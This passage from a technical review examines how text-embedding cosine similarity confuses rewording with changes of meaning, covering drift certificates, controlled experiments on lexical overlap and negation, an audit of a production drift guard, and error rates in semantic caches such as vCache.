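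| Texts | Encoder | Rewordings that changed the top ten | F1 of the drift radius | F1 of "always changes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | text-embedding-3-large | 81.2% | 0.131 | 0.90 |
| Questions | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 84.8% | 0.131 | 0.92 |
| Paragraphs | text-embedding-3-large | 62.6% | 0.148 | 0.77 |
| Paragraphs | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 73.3% | 0.137 | 0.85 |

Koomullil attributes the low scores to the radius containing both rewordings that changed the results and rewordings that didn't. This implies that the test flagged a new rewording only if it drifted farther than every rewording used to set the radius. If 17 of the 25 rewordings set the radius and the order is random, a new one drifts that far 1 time in 18, or 5.6% of the time.

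Even if all of those alarms were correct, F1 for the OpenAI encoder would be only about 0.13 on questions and 0.16 on paragraphs. The measured scores are close to these limits. Reaching 0.65 on questions would have required alarms for at least 39% of the rewordings, and a radius set by the largest of 17 drifts can't produce that many. The test was almost certain to fail, so it doesn't tell us whether drift is related to changes in the results. A lower cutoff might have worked better.

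The low scores don't contradict the robust similarity bound either, because it guarantees the same top ten only if the score gap between the tenth and eleventh documents is larger than 2 R_inv. If the drift radius R_inv is 0.40, for example, the gap must exceed 0.80. With a gap of 0.01, the top ten can change without violating the bound.

A certificate is sound if it never guarantees something false. Usefulness needs a separate measure, because a certificate that never guarantees anything is also sound. For rankings, we could measure the fraction of texts the bound certifies, out of those whose top ten stayed the same under every rewording. Koomullil doesn't report this. For questions, more than 80% of individual rewordings changed the top ten, so there may have been few stable cases to certify.

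The selective gap doesn't fill this role. Koomullil suggests blocking a result if its gap is negative and using a separately trained predictor for ranking changes. With text-embedding-3-large, all 64 paragraphs would pass the gap check, even though 62.6% of the tested rewordings changed the top ten. The gap contains no information about how close the documents' similarity scores are.

A top ten can change without getting worse, since the document in tenth place may be replaced by an equally relevant one. With the OpenAI encoder, the average overlap between the old and new top tens was 0.73 for questions and 0.82 for paragraphs. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) measures how rewording affects task performance. It tests three encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2 and the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on paraphrased versions of 19 English datasets. The average score fell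 from 70.45 to 68.14 or 66.50, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases. Rewording therefore reduced average performance noticeably but moderately, even though it can easily change individual rankings.

### Data, encoders and commercial interest

Both pilots use the same dataset of general-knowledge questions and Wikipedia text. Koomullil describes the questions as adversarial, so the failure rate may be lower for ordinary searches. Prescriptions, contracts and patents use other vocabulary and have other kinds of small but important differences, and Koomullil leaves tests in these areas to future work.

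Models assigned all the labels in the pilots. The pilots had no human check like the one by Michail and colleagues, so we don't know how often a pharmacist or lawyer would reject a rewording that all three judges accepted.

The encoders are also old by the standards of December 2026. OpenAI released text-embedding-3-large in January 2024, and all-mpnet-base-v2 dates from 2021. Koomullil had predicted that their median gaps would differ by at least a factor of two, but the differences were smaller. This result is weak evidence about newer designs. Koomullil left out a third encoder, from Cohere, for budget reasons and proposes a follow-up with two to four more encoders and two or three other collections of text. The software can already run other encoders, and labelling new variants would be the main expense.

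Koomullil, the sole author, has a commercial interest in the subject. Koomullil founded and runs Ascendr, which builds "evidence-grounded AI systems" for areas such as intellectual property and research, according to a company press release (Ascendr, 2026). The certificates extend the company's earlier work, which *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) applied to patents. The code is public, but commercial users need a separate licence from Koomullil.

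Koomullil registered the predictions in advance and reports the ones that failed, including the poor result on questions, so selective reporting is less of a concern. But the paper's case for using the certificates in practice relies on the 64 paragraphs, whose edits moved the embeddings unexpectedly far.

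## Experiments that hold wording constant

Writers usually reverse a sentence's meaning by inserting or replacing one word, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. A test that compares reversals with paraphrases is therefore confounded by the amount of rewording. If the reversal's embedding is closer to the original's, the encoder may have missed the change of meaning, or the paraphrase's embedding may be farther away only because more words changed.

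Lexical overlap can be measured as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two texts. The dose instruction and its 200 mg version share six of eight words, an overlap of 0.75. The nurse's rewording shares only "not", "20" and "mg" with the original, three of eleven words, or 0.27. The gap was wider in the texts Frias collected, where overlap with the original averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements.

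Frias argues that careful writing can't remove the confounder, because languages form a negation by adding something to an existing sentence. Frias's first attempt, a hand-written set meant to match the wording, supports this, since the average overlap was still 0.721 for one kind of pair and 0.520 for the other.

### The factorial experiment

For the final set, Frias generated four variants of each original text, crossing the decision (same or opposite) with the overlap (high or low). No encoder was involved in choosing the variants. For the dose instruction, the four could be:

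| | Most words kept | Few words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | The dose must never exceed 20 mg | Do not give more than 20 mg |
| Opposite decision | The dose must always exceed 20 mg | Always give more than 20 mg |

Frias tested nine encoder configurations, built from seven models with different prefixes or vector lengths, on two tasks. The first was to judge whether two hypotheses were the same, and the second whether a rewritten instruction still contained its constraint. Each task had 40 pairs made from ten original texts, for a total of 80.

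The score is AUROC, which here is the probability that a random pair with the same decision has a higher cosine similarity than a random pair with opposite decisions. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that pairs with opposite decisions always have the higher similarity.

| Comparison | AUROC over nine configurations and two tasks |
|---|---|
| Low-overlap restatements against high-overlap reversals | exactly 0 in 13 of 18 cases, at most 0.040 in the rest |
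| Same against opposite decision, overlap matched | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| High against low overlap, decision matched | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The first row imitates how people naturally write test cases. A program that only counted shared words would also score about 0 on it, so the result is not evidence that the encoders misread the reversals. The result is also unlikely to be a fluke, because the chance of all ten original texts pointing the same way by luck is 2 in 1,024.

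The last row is a check that the experiment works, and it shows how closely cosine follows wording. Frias set the two overlap levels far apart, which makes a high AUROC easier to reach. Splitting pairs within one level at their median overlap lowered the AUROC to between 0.62 and 0.93, still well above chance for most configurations.

With the overlap matched, the median AUROC was 0.740 on one task and 0.728 on the other. If cosine were unrelated to the decision, a score from 40 pairs would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.09, so chance could explain the lowest scores but not the highest. Reversals also moved the embedding farther than restatements did in 29 of 36 matched comparisons. Without matching, restatements moved it farther every time, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias briefly treated that unmatched result as a main finding, until a review of the study's claims found that it came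 from the wording.

The most important distinction for a drift check is between a complete reversal of meaning and a paraphrase when both keep most of the original words. On this contrast, the two strongest configurations, versions of the encoders bge and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90. These scores are probably too high, because they are the best two of nine and come from only ten pairs of each kind. The 95% interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Still, luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because eight of the 18 contrasts were above chance by more than their margin of error, and luck alone would produce fewer than one.

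The experiment has other limits. One language model generated the texts, which are short software and clinical instructions, and one person labelled them.

### Missing or outweighed

Encoders could fail on natural test cases because they don't register the reversal, or because they register it and the change of wording counts for more. A small model shows how far apart the two designs can be when the second explanation is true. Suppose the cosine between a text and its variant is

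1 − 0.30 × (1 − overlap) − 0.05 if the decision is reversed

With Frias's two overlap levels, 0.72 and 0.06, this gives:

| Overlap with the original | Same decision | Opposite decision | Threshold that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.916 | 0.866 | 0.89 |
| 0.06 | 0.718 | 0.668 | 0.69 |

This imaginary encoder's score changes with every reversal, so its AUROC is 1 when the overlap is matched. But in the natural comparison, the reversal scores higher than the restatement (0.866 versus 0.718), so the AUROC is 0. The difference in wording changes the score by about 0.20, while reversing the decision changes it by only 0.05.

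The best threshold also differs by 0.20 between the two rows. For the real encoders, Frias found shifts of 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Software with a fixed threshold doesn't account for the overlap, and using a single threshold lowered the encoders' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of pair) by 0.05 to 0.15.

A larger set of sentences has the same pattern. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, had a language model write sentences around 1,200 words and then vary them. They measured the average angle between each sentence's embedding and those of its variants. Three of their seven models are shown here:

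| Change to the sentence | SBERT | SimCSE | LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 18.1° | 9.4° | 12.4° |
| One word replaced by an antonym | 27.2° | 21.0° | 17.0° |
| Negation added | 38.5° | 26.8° | 21.8° |
| Whole sentence paraphrased | 42.6° | 26.2° | 27.2° |

The synonym and the antonym each replace one word, so the amount of rewording is roughly the same in the first two rows. In all seven models, the antonym moved the embedding farther than the synonym did, so the models do respond to meaning. But a paraphrase moved it farther than the antonym in every model. Negation also moved it less than a paraphrase did, except in SimCSE, where the two were almost equal.

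*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It trained simple linear classifiers on the vectors to tell positive sentences from negative ones, and they were right up to 91.3% of the time. But the average cosine between two sentences of the same polarity was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two of opposite polarity. The cosine depended mostly on the sentences' topics. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found 13 entries in BERT's vectors that responded strongly to negation. A cosine adds up hundreds of entries, so sharp changes in a few can have little effect on the total.

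The signal may depend on how the negation is phrased. *Similarity Is Not Logic* reports alignment scores of 0.65 for "not a", 0.59 for "without a" and 0.53 for "no" in the image-and-text encoders it examined. A classifier fitted to sentences with "not" may therefore do worse on sentences with "without".

For the stronger encoders, then, the evidence favours the second explanation, that the vectors contain the distinction but wording outweighs it. For the weakest configurations in Frias's experiment, matched scores near 0.5 could mean that the distinction is missing from the vector, that it is too weak to detect with 80 pairs, or that it is present but hardly affects the cosine.

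### The comparison a certificate needs

The matched design tests whether an encoder can distinguish a reversal from a paraphrase when nothing else differs. The natural design tests whether a similarity decision will be right on the texts that people write. A certificate for those texts depends on the natural design's results, because the selective gap usually compares a single-word change of meaning with a rewording that replaces most of the words.

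For the imaginary encoder, if the list of rewordings includes the one with a cosine of 0.718, R_inv² is 2 × (1 − 0.718) = 0.564. The closest reversal, at 0.866, gives an R_sig² of 0.268, so the gap is −0.296 even though every reversal changes the embedding. If the operator declares only high-overlap rewordings, R_inv² falls to 0.168 and the gap becomes 0.100. The certificate is then sound, but it no longer covers the nurse's rewording. The operator cannot narrow the list of meaning changes in the same way, because a mistyped dose will change one word even if the list excludes such cases.

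This may partly explain why surface changes passed more often than heavy paraphrases in Koomullil's pilot on HotpotQA questions. Matched experiments still help in deciding what to do about a negative gap. If the distinction is in the vectors, a different comparison or further training could bring it out.

Newer and larger encoders still fail some natural comparisons. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent encoders with 8 and 12 billion parameters, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model built on Gemma 3. Each test had an original, a paraphrase and a distractor that shared most of the original's words. An encoder passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. When the distractor was about another person or place, both encoders passed almost every time. They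 failed much more often on image captions that differed in an attribute or a relation, such as a motorcycle parked outside a building instead of inside it.

How often an encoder fails depends on how heavily the test paraphrases are reworded. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (also titled *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings*), started from sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added a negated copy of the first sentence. The negated copy was closer to the first sentence than the second sentence was in 99% of the pairs rated least similar, as expected, since those pairs were about different topics. It was also closer in 52% of the pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 23% of those rated above 0.8. That last figure is far from the complete inversion in Frias's natural comparison, probably because many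 of the highly rated pairs share most of their words.

### Controlled edits to meaning graphs

Asking a language model to change a sentence's meaning gives little control over what else it changes. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, edit a graph of the meaning instead. A parser converts the sentence into a graph whose nodes are things and events and whose links record who did what to whom. A rule changes one part of the graph, and a generator turns the result back into a sentence. For "The snake bites the tiger", the five rules work like this:

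- **Negation** marks a node as negated, so the snake doesn't bite the tiger.
- **Role swap** exchanges two nodes, so the tiger bites the snake.
- **Underspecification** deletes a node at the edge of the graph, so the sentence no longer mentions what the snake bites.
- **Antonym replacement** looks up a word's opposite in WordNet, a dictionary database.
- **Hypernym substitution** replaces a word with a more general one, such as "animal" for "snake".

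Because some edits barely change the meaning and the parser and generator make mistakes, Li and colleagues use a separate model to compare each new sentence with the original. They keep the new sentence only if the model assigns contradiction a probability above 90%. Two people checked 200 of the surviving pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them. They also judged 34% to 45% of the new sentences less fluent than the originals.

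An encoder passes this test if it places the original sentence closer to a paraphrase than to the edited sentence. Li and colleagues ran the test on 29 encoders. Paraphrases from PAWS, a dataset designed to have similar wording, had an average overlap of 0.90 with the originals, while those written by ChatGPT averaged 0.40. Both sets used the same editing rules and filter, so the comparison comes close to changing only the wording of the paraphrase.

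| Encoder | Failures with PAWS paraphrases | Failures with ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 4.5% | 18.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.7% | 29.5% |
| LaBSE | 2.7% | 44.7% |
| distiluse-base-v2 | 4.8% | 56.5% |

An encoder's score on PAWS is clearly a poor guide to its score on the ChatGPT set, whose paraphrases are more freely worded. LaBSE was the best of the 29 encoders on PAWS, where it failed 3% of cases, but it failed 45% on the ChatGPT set. Six encoders did worse than guessing on the ChatGPT set, although each had passed at least 76% of the PAWS cases. The two sets also contain different original sentences, which could account for some of the difference, but an increase as large as LaBSE's fits the confounder well.

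General benchmarks are not a good guide either. The ranking of the 29 encoders correlated at 0.54 with their ranking on MTEB, a widely used collection of embedding tasks. The encoder that ranked highest among them on MTEB came 19th here.

Averaged over the encoders, antonyms caused failures in 31% of cases, negations in 29%, role swaps in 21%, deleted details in 10% and more general words in 9%. Li and colleagues find the last figure plausible because a more general word changes the meaning only subtly, but this seems backwards, since a subtle change should be harder to detect. The filter is a more likely explanation. Replacing "snake" with "animal" doesn't normally contradict the original, so the few substitutions that pass the filter are unusual.

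The role swaps may also be too easy. In the published examples, "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau" becomes "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident", and a footballer named Thibaut Courtois becomes "Thibaut Sterling". The generator changed or invented names as well as swapping roles, which gives the encoder more differences to detect. The human check established that the meaning changed, but not that the rest of the sentence stayed the same. This could help explain why negation was among the hardest edits here and the easiest in *ALEE*, the later test with translations.

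A second filter kept subtler edits, to which the checking model assigned a 50% to 80% probability of being neutral. The best encoder passed 73% of these, compared with 82% of the contradictions. All of these tests are also much easier than Koomullil's, because each uses one paraphrase and one edit instead of 25 paraphrases and 15 edits.

### Training on near misses

If encoders give too little weight to a reversal, the obvious remedy is to train them on reversals. The usual method is contrastive training. Each example has an anchor text, a positive that should be close to it and a negative that should be far away. For one negative, the training program minimises

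−log [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ)) ]

where s₊ and s₋ are the anchor's cosines with the positive and the negative, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference.

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, measured how much retrieval worsens when encoders are trained on near misses, sentences that differ from the anchor in a negation, in word order or roles, or in a spatial relation. They trained four encoders on 100,000 question-and-answer examples, then trained the same four on a mixture in which 19% of the examples were near misses. They tested retrieval on NanoBEIR, a set of small search collections that the encoders had not trained on. They scored it with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

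| Encoder | Without near misses | With near misses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

All the encoders became worse at search. In return, the cosine between a sentence and its near miss fell clearly for negations and spatial changes, but less convincingly for changed roles and word order. These last two still did not form a separate group, so no encoder gained a threshold that would reject every kind of near miss.

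Ralev and colleagues attribute the conflict to geometry. They adapt an argument about image-and-text encoders, which holds that a vector that has to stay close to each of its topics ends up near the sum of the topics' vectors. A sum doesn't depend on order, so "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse" would get the same vector. The argument is only approximate for a transformer, because attention can give "nurse" a different vector when the nurse is the one calling. It is a reason to expect a conflict but doesn't determine how large the loss has to be.

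Some of the 40% loss may come from the training recipe. In the near-miss examples, the positive was the anchor itself, not a paraphrase. Its cosine is practically 1 from the start, so these examples don't train the encoder to keep rewordings close. The loss function also keeps pushing the near miss away after it is far enough from the anchor. With τ set to 0.1, a near miss at a cosine of 0.95 produces a training loss of 0.47, and one at 0.70 still produces 0.05. Stopping at 0.80 might be enough to separate a reversal from most paraphrases. Pushing farther moves a sentence about the same topic toward unrelated texts, which harms search. The training was also short, typically about four minutes per run, and the 40% figure comes from a single encoder.

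### What negation-aware and number-aware encoders cost

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 using 31,000 sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote a hedged version of each sentence, such as "I will probably go to school", as the positive and a negated version as the negative. Training lowered the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39.

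The paper tests the original and new encoders on NevIR, which has pairs of documents that differ in a negation and one question for each document. An encoder passes a pair only if it ranks the documents correctly for both questions, so guessing gives 25%. The original encoder passed 8.1% of pairs. It could score below guessing because an encoder that ignores the negation tends to prefer the same document both times. The new encoder passed 40.6%, but its average on the MTEB retrieval tasks was 35.8, down from 43.1 for the original. The paper describes the new encoder's general performance as competitive, which is true of the average over all 56 datasets (58.8 before and 57.1 after) but not of retrieval.

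The negated sentences caused the loss in retrieval. When Truong and colleagues trained on hedging data alone, the retrieval score on a smaller set of tasks stayed at about 48.8, and the negation scores didn't improve overall. The retrieval score fell to 30.9 with negation data alone and to 34.6 with both.

Using hedges as positives creates a problem for drift checks because it trains the encoder to place "will" and "will probably" close together. If this effect generalises to obligations, it could also pull "The dose must not exceed 20 mg" toward "The dose should probably not exceed 20 mg", a change that a drift check ought to catch.

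Other results suggest that the loss is avoidable. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) compared training with and without negatives written by fixed rules. Adding these negatives raised the AUROC for negation from 0.528 to 0.984 and hardly changed the share of searches that found the right item in the top ten. The searches were from one of the study's own retrieval tasks, so the result doesn't rule out a loss on unfamiliar collections like those in NanoBEIR. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), generated negatives improved retrieval, and those that kept the topic but broke a detailed requirement worked better than the default selection.

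| Training | Sensitivity to meaning, before and after | Retrieval, before and after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralev and colleagues, GTE-Small | lower cosines for negations and spatial changes | 0.481 → 0.442 | 8% |
| Truong and colleagues | 8.1% → 40.6% on NevIR | 43.1 → 35.8 | 17% |
| Adeola | 0.42% → 29.37% of rewrites closer than a false near-copy | 98.84% → 88.36% | 11% |
| *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* | 0.528 → 0.984 AUROC | 0.657 → 0.651 | 1% |

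The retrieval tests differ, so the losses are only roughly comparable. They matter less for a drift check, which never searches a collection. An operator could use a sensitive encoder for the check and an ordinary one for search, but would have to run both. The losses matter more for a semantic cache, because it normally uses the same vector to find a stored question and to decide whether its answer applies.

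Cao avoids the second encoder by leaving the model unchanged and changing how vectors are compared. For each entry of the vector, the method takes the amount that entry adds to the cosine with a paraphrase and subtracts the amount it adds to the cosine with a negation. It gives more weight to entries where the average difference is large. The software applies the weights only to tasks where negation matters, so search results stay the same. The weighting improved recognition of negations, but someone has to decide in advance which tasks need it.

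Encoders can have trouble when the same quantity is written in a different notation. In the test by Deng and colleagues, encoders were right 62% of the time when the figures were decimals such as 0.5, but did no better than guessing with four-digit whole numbers. The encoders also treated 8% and 0.08 differently. An encoder trained to be highly sensitive to digits could therefore change its embedding too much when someone rewrites 20 mg as 0.02 g. Deng and colleagues recommend designs that handle numbers separately from words. *NumColBERT* (2026) adds number handling to a type of search model that stores a vector for every token, using a method it describes as non-intrusive.

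### Comparing the tokens after the search

Ralev and colleagues recommend using ordinary embeddings for the search and adding a second model, a verifier, to examine the top 100 results. The verifier's input is a table of cosines between every query token and every candidate token.

MaxSim, a common way to summarise this table, averages the best match for each query token. It improved search rankings the most when the encoder stayed fixed, but it gave near misses almost the same score as identical sentences because it ignores where each match is. For example, every word in "the nurse called the doctor" has a close match in "the doctor called the nurse". A small transformer that reads the whole table can use the positions. It gave much lower scores to 5,964 near misses kept out of training, especially when the encoder was trained along with it.

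A model that reads both texts together can do better on negation than one that embeds them separately. In the study by Truong and colleagues, the language model Llama-3-8B passed 74% of the NevIR pairs without special training, compared with 40.6% for their encoder. However, Llama-3-8B is far larger than the encoder and has to run again for every pair of texts.

When a verifier is used, the robust similarity bound can still guarantee that a rewording passes the similarity threshold, but not that the verifier's output stays the same. To establish that, the operator has to run the verifier on every declared rewording and repeat this for each new document.

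## Audits of similarity thresholds in deployed software

Frias also audited a drift guard that runs in a production system and relies on cosine similarity alone. The guard embeds an instruction and its rewritten version, and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it raised no alarms.

### A drift guard that accepted everything

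One of the instructions was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Replacing "Withhold" with "Administer" produced a cosine of 0.9608, far above the threshold.

None of the other edits came close to triggering the alarm either, since the lowest cosine among the 56 was 0.832. The guard also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so it accepted every text in the test.

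A higher threshold would hardly have helped, because the two ranges overlap almost completely. Frias used the correct answers to search for the best possible threshold, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.573 on one test set and 0.550 on the other, compared with 0.5 for accepting everything.

The table gives the results by kind of edit. Each AUROC is the chance that a faithful rewrite is closer to the original than an edit of that kind is.

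| Edit | AUROC, project's own test set | AUROC, separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" becomes "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The guard performed close to chance on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings, and much worse on weaker obligations and changed quantities, such as a typo that turns 20 mg into 200 mg. Over all the edits in the separately written set, the AUROC was 0.267, so a guard that raised an alarm when two texts were too similar would have ranked the edits better than the real guard did, although only because of how people tend to write reversals and restatements.

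### Why a stability certificate would pass this guard

A certificate for this guard would have to show that the guard accepts every declared rewording. If the original instruction is the fixed text, its similarity to itself is 1, so the decision margin is 0.40. The least similar of the 15 faithful rewrites has a cosine of 0.869 with the original, which is a distance of 0.51. That distance exceeds the margin, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound can't certify the rewrite. The angular bound does certify it, because the rewrite is 29.7° from the original and the guard accepts everything within 53.1°.

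The guard would therefore qualify for a valid certificate by a wide margin. But none of the 56 harmful edits moved the embedding by more than 33.7°, so the guard accepts them all for the same reason it accepts the rewrites. Lowering the threshold further would make the guard even easier to certify but less useful.

Koomullil's second list would reveal the problem. In the project's own test set, every weakened obligation was closer to its original than any faithful rewrite was to its original. The selective gap is therefore negative for any instruction whose lists include at least one weakened obligation and one faithful rewrite.

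### Thresholds in other software

The guard is only one system, so Frias also searched public code for similar checks. A keyword search found 36 candidates. Of the 11 that Frias opened and read, nine compared a cosine similarity with a fixed threshold, and these thresholds ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. One automatically merges two entities if their similarity reaches 0.95. The sample is too small and informal to estimate how common such checks are.

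Frias then applied five thresholds already in use (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) to the sentence pairs from the factorial experiment. With nine encoder configurations and two tasks, this gave 90 combinations. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. Even the best combination, chosen after seeing the results, made the wrong decision about 30% of the time when both kinds of pair were weighted equally.

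Two of the software components in the introductory table did badly at their default settings:

- The LlamaIndex answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often.
- The LangChain redundancy filter treated a document that disagreed with another as a duplicate, and dropped it, in 20% to 90% of cases.

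Frias tested both on the study's own texts rather than in a working product, so users may see different rates. The four test suites Frias examined contained no pair of texts with similar wording and opposite decisions, so a developer who ran them would have had no warning.

### Repairs that failed on new data

Frias tried three repairs. The simplest was to replace the guard's encoder with mxbai, one of the two strongest encoders in the factorial experiment. The second corrected for wording by fitting a rule that uses both the cosine and the lexical overlap. The third replaced the cosine with an entailment model, which takes both sentences together as input and predicts whether one follows from the other.

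| Repair | Project's own test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder, same kind of check | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine corrected for overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

A score of 0.5 is chance in every row. The correction for overlap looked promising on the project's own test set, and Frias had predicted that it would score at least 0.70 on a separately written set. It fell short because the relation between wording and meaning was different there. In the project's own set, faithful rewrites shared between 11% and 50% of their words with the original and harmful edits shared about 65% on average, so high overlap was a useful warning sign. In the separately written set, the overlap of faithful rewrites ranged from 6% to 79%, which made high overlap an unreliable sign of a harmful edit.

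The samples are small. The project's own set has 26 harmful edits and only five faithful rewrites, so changing the decision on one rewrite shifts balanced accuracy by 0.10. The other set has 30 edits and ten rewrites. The entailment model's score of 0.533 has a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.71, so a modest real benefit is possible. One person labelled everything, and the separate author was a language model without access to the earlier texts or code.

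The guard caught none of the 56 edits, and this finding is more secure than these comparisons. If the edits were drawn independently from those the guard might receive, we could be 95% confident that it would catch at most about 5% of such edits. The edits' cosines were also far from the threshold, so a few different examples would probably not have changed the result.

### Error rates in semantic caches

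A semantic cache makes the same kind of decision about questions, and the available tests are far larger. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, replayed 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 web searches through a cache that started empty. Both collections come from the vCache project, which sorted the queries into groups that can share an answer. A hit is a reused stored answer, and an error is a hit from the wrong group. The hit and error rates are both shares of all requests.

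| Threshold | Chatbot prompts: hits | Chatbot prompts: errors | Web searches: hits | Web searches: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a common default, 40% of the reused answers for web searches were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 removed most of the errors but also seven-eighths of the hits.

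In the chatbot figures, raising the similarity threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halves the number of hits, yet about 7% of the hits are wrong at both thresholds. If similarity were a good guide to whether a hit is correct, closer matches would be more reliable.

Errors in the labels probably explain this. The collections put "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card" in different groups, although one answer would serve both. Xin and Abouelseoud had a reviewer examine such matches without seeing the labels. They estimate that, among the supposed errors at 0.97 and above, 82% of the chatbot matches and 88% of the search matches were acceptable. Counting those matches as correct lowers the chatbot error rate at 0.97 from 5.2% to about 1%.

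The reviewer also checked matches with similarity between 0.80 and 0.97, where the labels were more accurate. After correcting the table with those results, roughly 7% of the chatbot prompts and 22% of all searches would get a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.80. These estimates are rough because each correction relies on one person's judgement of 25 matches.

The rates also depend on which queries the cache stores. Xin and Abouelseoud stored every query, even after a hit, so a later paraphrase usually had a close match. *Similarity Is Not Validity* describes a cache that stores a query only after a miss. On the same chatbot collection, with a threshold of 0.90, 84.2% of that cache's hits were wrong. Both studies used the collection's own groups, so label errors can't account for such a large difference. A likely cause is that with fewer stored questions, the nearest one is more often about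 something else but still similar enough to pass the threshold. The two studies may also have used different versions of the encoder.

### vCache's learned rule

vCache, the curve-fitting cache that Schroeder and colleagues designed, has a separate rule for each stored question instead of a fixed threshold. It learns the rule from the queries it sends to the language model:

1. The cache embeds a new query and finds the most similar stored question, with similarity s.
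2. From earlier queries matched to that question, it estimates the probability p that the stored answer is right for the new one.
3. It makes a random choice, weighted by p, between serving the stored answer and calling the model.
4. If it calls the model, it checks whether the stored answer agrees with the new one and keeps the result as a label for that stored question. Short answers have to match exactly. For longer ones, a language model judges whether they agree.

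The estimate in the second step assumes that p rises with similarity along an S-shaped curve:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t)))

Here t is the similarity at which the stored answer is right half the time, and γ sets how steep the curve is. The cache fits both numbers separately for each stored question.

The random choice keeps the error within δ, the operator's limit. A reply is wrong only if the cache serves the stored answer and that answer is wrong. If the cache calls the model with probability c, this happens with probability (1 − c)(1 − p). To keep it at or below δ, the cache needs

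c ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − p)

With an error limit of 1%, the cache can serve a stored answer in only 10% of cases if the answer's probability of being right, p, is 90%. It can serve the answer half the time if p is 98%, and always if p is 99% or higher. Because the cache estimates p from a few labels, it uses a cautious lower value and so calls the model more often.

The guarantee assumes that queries are independent and that the S-shaped curve is correct for every stored question. Schroeder and colleagues support the curve with a plot that pools all stored questions and separate plots for the two with the most labels, 42 and 33. Most stored questions have far fewer labels, so the curve is hard to check where the cache relies on it most. In the experiments, the software uses a cautious value only for t, although the proof uses cautious values for both t and γ.

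The guarantee counts a reply as "correct" if it agrees with what the language model would have answered, even if the model would have been wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) built a similar cache in front of a model that was right only 8% to 38% of the time, and found that 62% to 92% of the cache's hits were wrong when checked against the true answers.

### The hits that vCache gives up

To measure what vCache loses by being cautious, Schroeder and colleagues compared it on the chatbot prompts with a version that fits the same curves but treats the estimates as exact.

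| Method | Errors | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.98 | 4.1% | 53% |
| Learned curves, no guarantee | 2.1% | 68% |
| vCache with a 5% limit | 2.0% | 54% |
| vCache with a 2% limit | 0.5% | 41% |

With a 5% error limit, vCache makes half as many errors as the fixed threshold at almost the same hit rate, but its hit rate is 14 percentage points lower than that of the learned curves at the same actual error rate. An operator who wants at most 2% errors and sets the limit to 2% loses 27 points of hit rate, because the cache then makes only a quarter of the errors the limit allows.

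Other teams measured a greater loss of reuse. In tests by Cui and colleagues, vCache made only 12% to 55% of the errors its limit allowed on streams in random order. It can't reuse a stored answer until that answer's question has at least four labels of its own, and between 33% and 64% of its decisions involved a question with fewer. With a 2% limit, it reused answers for 30% of the chatbot prompts. Xin and Abouelseoud copied vCache's decision rule line by line and got hit rates between 1.2% and 3.6% on the same prompts, even with a limit of 7%.

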